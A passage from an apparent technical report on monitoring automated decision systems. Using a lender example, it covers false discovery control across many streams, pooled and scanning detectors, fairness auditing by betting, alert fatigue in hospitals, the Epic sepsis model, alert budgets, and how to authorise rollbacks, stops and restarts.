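| False non-discovery rate | the expected share of changed streams among those not flagged | relying on whatever hasn't raised an alarm |

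The last measure matters for standardised exams, an example from Lu and colleagues. Each question in the pool is a stream, which changes when somebody leaks the question. Examiners mostly need to know how many of the questions still in use have leaked.

The FDR depends on how often real faults occur. If the lender has twelve real faults a year and detects each of them once, 94% of its alarms are false when it has 200 false alarms a year, and 8% are false when it has one. With no real faults, every alarm would be false under either setting.

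The number of false alarms per period is the easiest to control, because the expected numbers for each stream can be added together whether or not the streams are related. But the alarms may arrive in bunches, especially if the same decisions appear in several streams. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) instead caps the chance of at least one false alarm within a moving window, and sets the alarm limits by simulation. If the lender's false alarms were independent and averaged one a year, the chance of at least one in any 30 days would be about 8%.

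### Why no monitor can promise a low FDR

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that no monitor can both detect faults reasonably quickly and guarantee an FDR below 10% whenever somebody looks. Any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case FDR of 100%.

To prove this, suppose nothing has changed in any stream. If the ARL is finite, the monitor will eventually raise an alarm. If we stop then, every alarm raised is false, so 100% of the alarms are false. The worst-case chance of any false alarm is also 100%, for the same reason. Stopping at the first alarm is realistic, since that is when most organisations would look.

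An infinite ARL would avoid the problem, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that e-processes can then keep the FDR below a chosen level at any stopping time. The price is that the worst-case detection delay has no upper limit. For monitors with a finite ARL they propose a substitute, the error over patience:

error over patience = largest possible value of (FDR when monitoring stops / expected time until it stops)

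The maximum covers every stopping rule and every pattern of changes. Keeping it below α limits the FDR to at most α times the expected length of monitoring. Suppose the lender updates its streams once a day and sets α = 1/365. If it stops after a week on average, the FDR is at most 1.9%. The limit rises to about 10% if it stops after an average of 36 days, and to 100% after an average of a year. With this α, the first false alarm also takes at least a year on average.

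The procedure that achieves this gives each stream its own e-detector and ranks the streams by the results. With K streams, it flags the top k if the kth largest value is at least

K / (k × α)

and it uses the largest k for which this holds. One stream alone has to reach 200 × 365 = 73,000, but if twenty streams look suspicious together, 3,650 each is enough. This helps when a fault affects many groups, although strong evidence in nineteen streams also makes it easier to flag a twentieth that is sound. The proof allows the streams to be related, provided that each stream's bets stay fair even to someone who has seen the past data of all the others.

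The impossibility result assumes that the data can determine when somebody looks. If the lender reports its flagged streams on fixed dates, such as the last day of each month, it can control the FDR. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) does this with a limit that rises in proportion to the time elapsed. For an FDR of 10%, a single stream's limit would be 2,000 on the first day and 730,000 after a year, ten times the fixed limit of 73,000. For a group with 1,000 decisions a day, the higher limit adds about 14 hours to the delay, which seems modest. The method also lets the lender add streams when it opens a new region.

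A lender that knows roughly how often faults occur can instead calculate the probability that each stream has changed and raise an alarm for any stream where it exceeds 90%. This keeps the average FDR below 10%, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the assumed frequency of faults is. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), an overview of the field, covers this and other Bayesian methods.

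### Pooling streams that change together

A faulty update may affect several groups at once, and their combined evidence can reach a limit before any single stream does. Suppose the lender has 100 groups of equal size and an update doubles the harm rate in five of them, adding 50 harmful decisions a day. Assume again that the lender knows every outcome immediately. The table compares four monitors, each with a limit that guarantees at most one false alarm a year on average.

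| Monitor | Approximate delay | Extra harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One CUSUM for everyone, designed for a rate of 1.05% | 14 days | 700 |
| 100 separate CUSUMs, until the first alarm | 2.7 days | 140 |
| A CUSUM for every possible set of five groups | 40 hours | 80 |
| One CUSUM for the right five groups, known in advance | 18 hours | 40 |

Not knowing which five groups have changed costs less than a day. There are 75 million possible sets of five, but the limit rises only by the logarithm of that number, about 18. (With 100 separate CUSUMs, each affected group's own monitor takes about 4.5 days on average. These delays vary widely by chance, so the first of the five alarms usually comes much sooner.)

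Computing time is a bigger obstacle. A lender that doesn't know how many of its 100 groups are affected has about 10³⁰ possible subsets to search. Halme and Koivunen describe a method called SUM-CuSum that needs much less computation. It runs one CUSUM per stream and raises an alarm when the sum of the scores reaches a limit. It also works when the fault reaches the groups at different times, as it would if the lender installed an update region by region. It detects faults somewhat later than a search of the subsets would, but the difference becomes negligible relative to the total detection delay as false alarms become rarer.

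Adding up every stream's score includes noise from the unaffected streams. If only a few streams are likely to change, the lender can ignore or shrink weak evidence before adding it. One such method assumes each stream has, say, a 10% chance of being affected, so a stream contributes little unless its own evidence is strong.

Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated streams of normally distributed data, with an ARL of about 1,000. The change affected 1, 25, 50 or all 100 streams, with the same total strength each time. The three methods designed for sparse changes were fastest when one stream changed, but lost their advantage as more streams changed. A method that estimates all the changes jointly and shrinks the estimates towards a common point became more competitive as the number of affected streams grew. The standard GLR, which fits the size of the change in each stream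 separately, performed fairly steadily across these cases, but a method matched to the type of change beat it when one stream changed and when all did.

The GLR's weakness is the number of things it has to estimate. When the size of the change is unknown in each of K streams, the lower bound on the worst-case delay grows with

ln(ARL) + (K/2) × ln(ln(ARL))

For one stream and an ARL of 1,000, the two terms are 6.9 and 1.0. For 100 streams, the second term rises to 97. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula is an approximation for very long ARLs. Still, the effect of not knowing the size of a change is clearly no longer negligible when there are many streams.

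A pooled alarm shows that something has changed, but not in which stream. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) pools the streams to reject the hypothesis that all of them are sound, then tests individual streams before identifying any as unsound. The lender could similarly start an investigation on a pooled alarm and wait for separate evidence before it suspends lending decisions for one group.

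### Sending reviewers where the evidence is

Pooling doesn't help if only one group has changed and reviewers read five of its files a day. Halme and Koivunen describe several ways to choose which groups to examine. The simplest is a scan, in which reviewers take random files from one group and update its CUSUM after each file. If the CUSUM returns to zero, they move on to the next group, and if it reaches the limit, they raise the alarm.

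With 100 groups of equal size, the scan would reduce the lender's average delay from about 620 days to about 70. Most visits end after a single acceptable file, so a round of all 100 groups takes about 320 reviews, less than a day's work. In the group whose rate has doubled, only about one visit in a hundred leads to a run that reaches the limit, so the scan takes about 64 days to start such a run and another six to finish it.

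Mathematicians have proved that such a scan is nearly optimal, even compared with a monitor that sees every stream all the time. The proof applies in the limit where false alarms are extremely rare and the final run is so long that the search is a negligible part of the delay. The lender is far from that limit, since the search takes up nine tenths of its delay.

If reviewers can examine several streams at once, they can choose those with the highest scores. They may keep returning to the same few groups, so one variant adds a small bonus to the score of every stream they haven't examined. In experiments, a small bonus worked better than none, but nobody has found a simple way to set the best value. Thompson sampling needs no bonus because it chooses streams at random, with more suspicious ones more likely to be chosen. In every version, the files reviewed within a group still have to be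 a random sample, and the lender has to weight its results by group size before using them to estimate the overall harm rate.

### Five drift detectors under repeated use

Many organisations monitor inputs as well as harm, often with a separate test for every variable. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured false alarms from five common detectors under continuous monitoring. The five were the population stability index (PSI), the usual measure in banking; the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (KS), which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions; MMD and LSDD, which measure the distance between whole distributions; and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell new data from old.

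The PSI raised frequent false alarms in small batches and became much more stable in batches of more than about 200 observations. KS, MMD and LSDD fluctuated at every batch size but were more reliable than the PSI when data were scarce.

Batch size probably explains the PSI's behaviour. With ten income bands and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 divided by the batch size. For 50 applicants that is 0.18, just below the conventional limit of 0.2, so a third or more of the batches would exceed the limit even without drift. For 200 applicants the average is 0.045, and false alarms almost disappear. A lender that splits its applicants by group, region and hour can easily end up with batches of 50.

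The paper also reports results for a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real drift. With 200 tests at the 5% level, the lender would expect ten false alarms in every round. After the correction, the chance of any false alarm in a round is at most 5%, but a difference has to reach 3.7 standard errors instead of 2. To have a 50% chance of detecting the same drift, the lender would need batches three and a half times as large. The same correction lengthens the small group's CUSUM delay by only about 40%, because the CUSUM limit already allows for a year of testing. A Bonferroni correction across variables doesn't prevent false alarms from building up when the lender repeats the whole round every day.

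### Testing whether two groups get the same treatment

All these monitors compare a stream with its own past or with a tolerated rate, whereas a fairness test compares two groups with each other. The test can detect a disparity that has existed since launch, but it misses a fault that harms both groups equally.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, turn this comparison into a betting game. The null hypothesis is that the system's average output is the same for both groups. Each round takes one person from each, and multiplies the gambler's wealth by

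1 + λ × (output for group A − output for group B)

where the output might be 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refusal. With λ = 0.5, his wealth grows by half if only the applicant from group A is approved and falls by half if only the one from group B is. Otherwise it stays the same. An algorithm sets λ from past rounds and makes it negative if group B seems to be favoured. As in other betting tests, the auditor declares the system unfair when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α.

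Exact equality is often too strict a standard. To tolerate a gap of up to ε, the auditor splits the money between two gamblers, one for each direction of the gap, subtracts ε from the difference in each bet, and doubles the alarm limit. The expected number of rounds is then roughly proportional to 1/(gap − ε)², so a gap just above ε takes very many rounds to establish.

For more than two groups, Chugg and colleagues test each group against the next one in a list, which keeps the number of games small. This can be slow if the disparity is spread across several groups. If four groups have approval rates of 90%, 88%, 86% and 84%, each game compares rates only two points apart, and detection takes about nine times as long as comparing the first and last groups directly. Small groups also slow the test, because the gambler can't bet until there is new data from both groups. A group with 1% of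 decisions allows about 1,000 bets a day.

Chugg and colleagues tried the test on three datasets. In credit records, a model's default predictions differed by 3.4 percentage points between people with and without a university education who had the same actual outcome. In US census data, predictions of who had public health insurance differed by 9 points between people with and without sight problems. In synthetic health insurance data, the average predicted risk was 23.5% for men and 17.4% for women.

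Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the one observed. When repeated on every new batch without correction, the permutation test raised far too many false alarms. It was occasionally faster than betting, but only at settings where it flagged a fair model as unfair more than half the time. A version that halved the permitted error rate with each batch was usually slower than betting. The betting test stayed within its error limit and almost always needed the least data for a given rate of false alarms. The comparison did not include other sequential tests, so the results mainly show that a test designed to be used once works poorly when repeated.

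In another experiment, the model was fair for 400 rounds and then became unfair. The betting test still beat the corrected permutation test, but 400 rounds is a short history. The proof of the paper's general bound allows the detection delay to be as long as the fair period before the change. A lender that expects faults in its second year would do better to keep starting new betting tests, as an e-detector does.

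*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) shows how hard it is to judge cases near the tolerance. The auditor submits one person's data at a time to a model that predicts who has a high income, and stops when a likelihood ratio favours either violation or compliance. The tolerance was a gap of 5 points between men and women, and the auditor could make up to 4,000 queries. The table covers models that violated the tolerance, with 20 runs for each.

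| What the auditor compared | True gap | Average queries | Runs that found the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions for everyone | 17 points | 190–215 | all |
| Positive predictions for everyone | 9 points | 2,350–2,410 | 70–75% |
| Positive predictions for people with high incomes | 8 points | 2,490–2,750 | 20–30% |

The remaining runs were inconclusive, and none classified an unfair model as fair. The last row has the worst result partly because the auditor had only 3,362 people with high incomes to query. A single test on all the available data gave the correct result in at least 95% of the runs. The alarm limits come from Wald's test and have no exact guarantee here.

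The comparison in the last row, called equal opportunity, would require the lender to compare approval rates among applicants who would repay. That requires repayment labels, which arrive late and are incomplete. Approval rates for all applicants are available immediately, so they are practical for very large streams. *FairMon* (2026), a tool that displays fairness measures as decisions arrive, connects to the European Union's public database of content moderation decisions by large platforms. A gap in overall approval rates, however, may reflect real differences in what applicants can afford, so it is weaker evidence of harm than a gap among people who would have repaid.

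## Alert fatigue and what an alarm should trigger

Suppose the lender's system has four harmful shifts a year. Its monitor catches every one of them but also raises a false alarm every week. Staff then get 56 alarms a year, and few of them are real:

share of alarms that are real = 4 / (4 + 52) ≈ 7%

Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms when too many of them need no action. A new analyst has about a 40% chance of checking a dozen alarms, or eleven weeks' worth, without finding a real one, and by then may have stopped hurrying to check them.

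Alert fatigue makes staff slower to respond to alarms, and detection delay does not include that wait. The lender could raise the alarm limit until false alarms fell from 52 a year to one, at which point 80% of its alarms would be real. With 500 reviews a day, the higher limit adds about two days to the detection delay, or 2,000 excess harms per shift. That is worthwhile only if staff who trust the monitor respond at least two days sooner. If the monitor receives the outcomes of all 100,000 decisions, the higher limit adds only 15 minutes, and almost any gain in trust would justify it.

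### Overload and loss of belief

One explanation of alert fatigue is overload. People have limited attention, so each additional alert leaves less for the others. If this is right, response rates should fall as the number of alerts rises, even for alerts that have always been reliable. The remedy is fewer alerts or more staff.

The other explanation is that people learn how often an alarm is real and reasonably adjust their response. If so, they would keep answering a reliable alarm however often it sounds and ignore an unreliable one even if it sounds only once a month, and adding staff wouldn't help. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue from the hospital's record system, because its alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them.

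An alarm can be worth checking even when it is probably false. If 7% of the lender's alarms are real and a real shift causes 1,000 extra harmful decisions a day, leaving an alarm unchecked for a day results in an average of 70 extra harmful decisions, while checking it takes an analyst one morning.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested overload against a third explanation, desensitization, in which response fades because an alert is no longer new. They used records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received roughly 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share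 of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, whereas desensitization would have made it decline.

The first result fits overload, but the second fits loss of belief at least as well as overload, since a repeated reminder rarely contains new information. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which simple overload doesn't predict. However, the study compares clinicians with one another, and those who get many reminders may differ in other ways.

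Desensitization does seem to occur in some settings. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. By contrast, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts that appear only when a patient's genes affect how the body handles a painkiller. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. The alerts were specific, which would preserve clinicians' belief in them, but they were also rare, with 2,361 in five years, so the lack of overload could also explain the steady response.

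### Hospital alarms and drug warnings

Most measurements of alert fatigue come from hospitals. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026) cites estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms in intensive care are false or clinically insignificant, and that staff may hear up to 1,000 in a shift. According to studies cited in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, staff fail to respond in time to more than 60% of alarms. The same paper cites 98 alarm-related injuries, 80 of them fatal, that were reported between January 2009 and June 2012 to the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals.

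Drug alerts appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. A more recent review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), gives a median override rate of 87% for drug interaction alerts.

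These override rates overstate how often clinicians ignore warnings. In the 23 studies, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. At one hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of warnings. In a third of those overrides they said they would monitor the patient for the interaction, and in another 27% they said they would adjust the dose. If they did so, the warning had worked even though it was recorded as overridden. An organisation that wants to measure fatigue should therefore record what people did after an alarm as well as whether they overrode it.

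Evidence on remedies is more limited. The 2025 review describes an academic medical centre that found its doctors received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. It replaced the system with a more selective one, which reduced alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a study in which training nurses to set alarms for individual patients reduced both fatigue and false alarms. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found only single-site studies showing that severity levels, required explanations for overrides and machine-learning filters are feasible.

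Response times are harder to improve, or at least to measure. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025) compared response times before and after an intervention in two intensive care units. The average rose from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in the children's unit and from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds in the adult unit, and only the adult unit's increase approached statistical significance. These averages leave out every response that took more than 20 seconds, and those responses matter most for fatigue, so we can't tell from the study whether the intervention helped.

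### Alerts about one case and alarms about the system

An alert about a single case, such as one patient or one loan application, usually takes seconds to answer. A nurse may get hundreds in a shift, and ignoring an alert puts one patient at risk. An alarm about the whole system comes a few times a year, but it may take hours or weeks to investigate, and ignoring it may harm thousands of people.

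The hospital figures therefore don't apply directly to the lender's monitor. One alarm a week is unlikely to overload anyone, unless the same staff watch many other monitors. The greater danger is that staff will stop believing the alarms, because a few dozen false ones may be their only experience of the monitor.

The two kinds of alarm occur together when the automated system's job is to produce alerts. The hospital then needs to monitor how many alerts the system produces and how often they are right.

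### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many.

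Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression by comparing the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Although the number of patients fell by 35%, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

That increase doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers didn't measure the model's accuracy. Even a correct alert could be of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. The share of patients with alerts had already reached 11% after one week and 15% after two, so monitoring that share could probably have given warning before the complaints led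 to a pause.

In 2021 researchers at Michigan published an external validation, testing the model on patients whose data had not been used to build it. It was one of several such tests in which the model performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the area under the curve (AUC) in these tests. The AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, and guessing would give 0.5. One suspected weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection.

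Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

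Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce the total, but wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss most cases. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

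### From staff time to an alarm limit

An alert budget is the number of false alarms that an organisation can afford. The lender can calculate it from the time its analysts have:

false alarms per year = (hours available − hours for real shifts) / hours per false alarm

ARL = observations per year / false alarms per year

Suppose a lender's analysts can spend 200 hours a year on alarms. Four real shifts take 40 hours each to investigate, which leaves 40 hours for false alarms. If each false alarm takes four hours, the analysts have time for ten a year.

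The limit on false alarms depends on the share of alarms that are real, as well as on staff time. With ten false alarms and four real shifts a year, only 29% of alarms are real. If the lender wants at least half to be real, it can allow at most four false alarms a year. The monitor tests 182,500 reviewed decisions a year, so its ARL has to be about 45,600 reviews. For an e-detector, that number is also the alarm limit. If the lender has many streams, four is the yearly limit for all of them combined.

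The alarms won't arrive evenly. If false alarms are independent and average one a quarter, about one in twelve quarters will have three or more, so analysts need some spare time to handle them.

The expected number of real shifts is the least certain number in the calculation. The lender can start with its incident records, but these leave out any shift that nobody noticed. If a year passes with four false alarms and no real ones, the monitor may be working as designed, and the analysts' disappointment alone isn't a good reason to raise the limit.

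### Severity levels

The lender can set two limits on the same score. At the lower one, which produces about one false alarm a week, reviewers double their daily sample to 1,000 files and nobody investigates. At the higher one, which produces four false alarms a year, the monitor phones an analyst. After a shift to 2%, the score takes about 660 reviews to rise from the lower limit to the higher one. That takes 31 hours at the normal rate and 16 hours at the doubled rate, so doubling the sample prevents about 660 harmful decisions for each such shift.

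Each false alarm at the lower level leads to about 67 hours of extra reviewing before the score returns to zero. Over a year with 52 false alarms and four real shifts, the lender spends about 80 minutes reviewing for each harmful decision it avoids. That seems worthwhile when the harm is a loan that the borrower can't afford.

Alert levels affect how people respond. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a study of one specialist hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1.0%. The labels alone don't explain the difference, because the hospital assigned levels partly by how serious the problem was. Still, doctors disregarded almost all of the 52,146 reminders, so the lowest level is a poor choice for anything that needs a response.

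Forcing people to respond to a warning doesn't guarantee that they will follow it. At a hospital described in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, a doctor could override a warning only after getting a password from a pharmacist. Doctors still overrode 65% of the warnings, but they did so after hearing the pharmacist's reasons, which makes these overrides different from careless clicks. A similar rule for the lender's most serious alarms would let an analyst close one only after a colleague had agreed.

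### Grouping and evidence

If a corrupted credit file sets off 30 of the lender's streams, analysts should receive one alarm that lists all 30. Investigating the streams separately, at four hours each, would take 120 hours. Repeated alerts are common. In the clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, more than a quarter of the reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year.

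Grouping can hide a second fault that starts while staff are still working on the first. The lender can silence repeat alarms from streams already in the group, but it should send a new alarm if another stream crosses its limit or if the harm rate in the group rises sharply.

The alarm should also contain what the analyst needs to start work, including the number of harmful decisions found and the number expected, the affected groups, the estimated start of the shift, any software installed around that time and a few of the reviewed files. Including how many of the monitor's last ten alarms were real helps too, because analysts would otherwise rely on memory, which favors the most annoying alarms. Knight's 97 e-mails identified the fault, but nobody had told staff to treat them as alarms.

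An informative alarm is still useless to someone who can't act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists several design faults of this kind. One hospital alert prompting doctors to verify a patient's medications fired if they opened the record before the pharmacists had finished their part of the check. The lender can look for such faults by asking why staff closed each alarm and what they did next.

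### PACT and the risk of suppressing rare attacks

The easiest way to reduce alerts is to suppress those with low scores, but some of these may be serious. Security operations centres, whose analysts look for attacks on an organisation's computers, face this problem on a large scale. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of a million harmless daily events, analysts get 1,000 false alerts a day.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (May 2026) tried to reduce this load with *PACT*, which updates a screening model that selects the alerts analysts see. PACT uses ADWIN to detect changes in the model's scores. After a change, an analyst labels a small batch of events, half of them close to the model's threshold and half with the highest scores. Once PACT has at least 32 labels, it uses them to update the model.

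PACT was tested on two public datasets, AIT-ADS and BOTSv1, in which at most about 1% of events were malicious. The table compares it with leaving the model unchanged and with simply raising the threshold. Recall is the share of malicious events that the model flags, averaged over the periods that contained any.

| Dataset | Method | False alerts per million harmless events | Average recall | Malicious events missed |
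|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS | Unchanged model | 9,532 | 82% | 41 |
| AIT-ADS | PACT | 5,467 | 72% | 45 |
| AIT-ADS | Higher threshold | 536 | 70% | 319 |
| BOTSv1 | Unchanged model | 27,023 | 89% | 3,280 |
| BOTSv1 | PACT | 21,271 | 89% | 3,280 |
| BOTSv1 | Higher threshold | 28 | 34% | 22,273 |

PACT reduced false alerts by 43% on the first dataset and 21% on the second. On the first, average recall fell by ten percentage points, although PACT missed only four more malicious events. The average weights every period equally, so a few periods with very few malicious events pulled it down. The additional misses were therefore mainly isolated events, which may be the ones an analyst is least likely to notice in any other way. On the second dataset, recall did not fall, because most of PACT's updates came outside the single 47-minute attack.

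The higher threshold almost eliminated false alerts on BOTSv1 but missed about two thirds of the malicious events, so the number of false alerts alone was a misleading measure of its performance. Updating the model carelessly was just as bad. When ADWIN triggered the update but the analyst labelled randomly chosen events, the model flagged nearly every harmless event in BOTSv1.

The experiment counted alerts but did not measure fatigue. The labels came from the datasets and no analysts took part, so it is unknown whether analysts would have responded better to the shorter list. At a million events a day, PACT would still produce about 21,000 false alerts daily on data like BOTSv1.

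Checking a random sample of suppressed alarms is worthwhile for the lender, but it can't rule out rare disasters. If reviewers check 50 suppressed alarms and find none that were real, up to 6% of the rest could still be real. It is safer to decide which alarms nobody may suppress based on how much harm a missed one could do. An alarm for a sudden stop in all approvals in one region might qualify, even if it has been false every time so far.

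### Six possible responses

After an alarm, the lender has to choose a response. The main options differ in how soon they reduce harm and in the consequences if the alarm is false.

| Response | Effect on harm | Reversibility | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | none until someone finds the fault | nothing to reverse | an analyst's morning |
| Sample more | none directly, but brings the next decision forward | complete | about 67 hours of reviewing |
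| Route to humans | immediate for the cases routed | complete, apart from any backlog | 10 minutes per file |
| Slow down | immediate, in proportion to the reduction | complete once the queue has cleared | applicants wait |
| Roll back to the previous version | within minutes, if the update caused the fault | usually good | loss of the new version's improvements |
| Stop | immediate and total | the system can restart, but some applicants will have lost a purchase | everyone waits |

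As a compromise, the lender can send a small share of decisions to human reviewers, such as large loans or those from the group in which the monitor found the shift. High volume rules out reviewing everything: at ten minutes a file, all 100,000 decisions would take about 2,100 full-time staff. Reviewers may also miss the fault or make the same error, as Michigan's staff did.

A rollback is often the best first response because it is quick and takes little work. It works only if the previous version is ready to run and the update caused the fault. It won't fix a problem caused by a recession, and at Knight Capital, removing the new code made matters worse.

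Stopping is safe only if nothing worse happens while the system is off. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that the risk of death was 19% lower where emergency departments had introduced sepsis alerts. The result isn't specific to Epic's model and may partly reflect other improvements made at the same time. Still, a hospital that switches off its alerts may lose a benefit, so it needs some replacement, such as more frequent checks by nurses.

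### When a response should be automatic

An automatic response prevents the harm that would occur while the organisation waits for a person to decide. It is justified when

p > C / (C + B)

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, B is the harm that the response would prevent in that time, and C is the cost of the response if the alarm is false. Both have to be in the same unit, here harmful decisions.

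Suppose the alarm sounds in the evening and an analyst will see it 12 hours later. A shift to 2% would cause 500 extra harmful decisions overnight, so B is 500. Assume the previous version is slightly worse, so rolling back to it would cause 50 extra harmful decisions overnight. An automatic rollback is then justified if p is above 50/550, or 9%. If only half of all shifts come from updates, a rollback fixes only half of them, and p has to be above about 18%.

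A complete stop would delay 50,000 applicants. If the lender counts each delay as a hundredth of a harmful decision, C is 500, and an automatic stop is justified only when the alarm is more likely than not to be real.

The monitor with 52 false alarms a year shouldn't be allowed to trigger a rollback or a stop, because p, the probability that an alarm is real, is only 7%. With four false alarms a year, p is 50%, which is enough for a rollback and borderline for a stop. With one, p is 80%, and both are justified. Reducing false alarms therefore restores people's trust and also makes it possible to act on an alarm automatically, before anyone is awake.

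The size of the shift also matters. If the harm rate jumped to 10%, there would be 4,500 extra harmful decisions overnight, and a stop would be justified at any p above 10%. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so ten minutes of diagnosis cost $100 million. Even if a needless stop had cost $1 million, an automatic stop would have been justified at a probability of 1%.

These calculations assume that the response to an alarm works as intended. An automatic response can amplify an error, as it did in the forecasting system whose alarms kept its adapter in fast-learning mode. The lender should therefore let the monitor act only once before a person reviews the alarm, and only in ways the lender has rehearsed.

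### Who may stop the system

When nobody has clear authority to intervene, staff lose time looking for someone who does. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the US healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should settle who has authority before they introduce an AI tool. The article separates three decisions that may belong to different people: overriding the tool in one case, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back into use. It recommends drills to test whether the arrangement works. Schabacker also doubted that a nominal human check offers much protection if the hospital doesn't know how often reviewers catch serious errors.

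At the same event, Schabacker said that ECRI had received a contract from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help evaluate AI-enabled medical devices after deployment. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that a group of US hospitals will contribute 12 months of data for public dashboards and evaluation reports. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices but has no central way to track how they perform in use.

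The project may reveal faults that no single hospital has enough cases to detect, and it would give buyers independent evidence. But it is unlikely to replace a hospital's own monitor. Yesil describes a real-time system, but also calls the project infrastructure building rather than instant enforcement, with the dashboards still a long way off. If a hospital's alerts double next week, its staff will have to notice the increase and decide how to respond, as Michigan's did.

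The lender can use these estimates of harm to decide who can authorize each action. If a shift is real, each hour spent looking for a manager leads to 42 extra harmful decisions, while a needless rollback leads to about 50 over a whole night. The analyst on duty should therefore be able to roll back without approval. A stop affects far more people, so it might need approval from a duty manager who can be reached at any hour. Restarting is less urgent and easier to get wrong under pressure, so the decision should involve someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the number of loans.

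### Restarting the monitor

After an alarm, someone has to reset the monitor's score to zero. This is safe only if the investigation has found the system sound or staff have repaired it, because a reset discards all the evidence collected so far. If an analyst resets the score while the fault remains, whether by misjudging the alarm or just to clear the screen, the monitor needs about two more days to raise another alarm. The system makes about 2,000 more harmful decisions in that time.

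Because a repair may fail, the lender can give the score a head start afterward, for example at half the alarm limit. If the harm rate is still 2%, the next alarm comes after about 1.3 days instead of two, which prevents about 700 harmful decisions. If the repair worked, the score usually drifts back to zero within a few days, and the chance that it reaches the limit first is at most about 9%. Ramdas notes that such designs accept more false alarms later in exchange for a quicker response at the start.

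A staged restart reduces the risk further. Suppose the repaired system handles only 5% of applications at first, while an older version handles the rest, and reviewers draw all 500 of their daily files from that 5%. They collect evidence about the repair as quickly as they would after a full restart, because the monitor's speed depends on the number of reviews. But if the repair has failed, the system makes 50 extra harmful decisions a day instead of 1,000.

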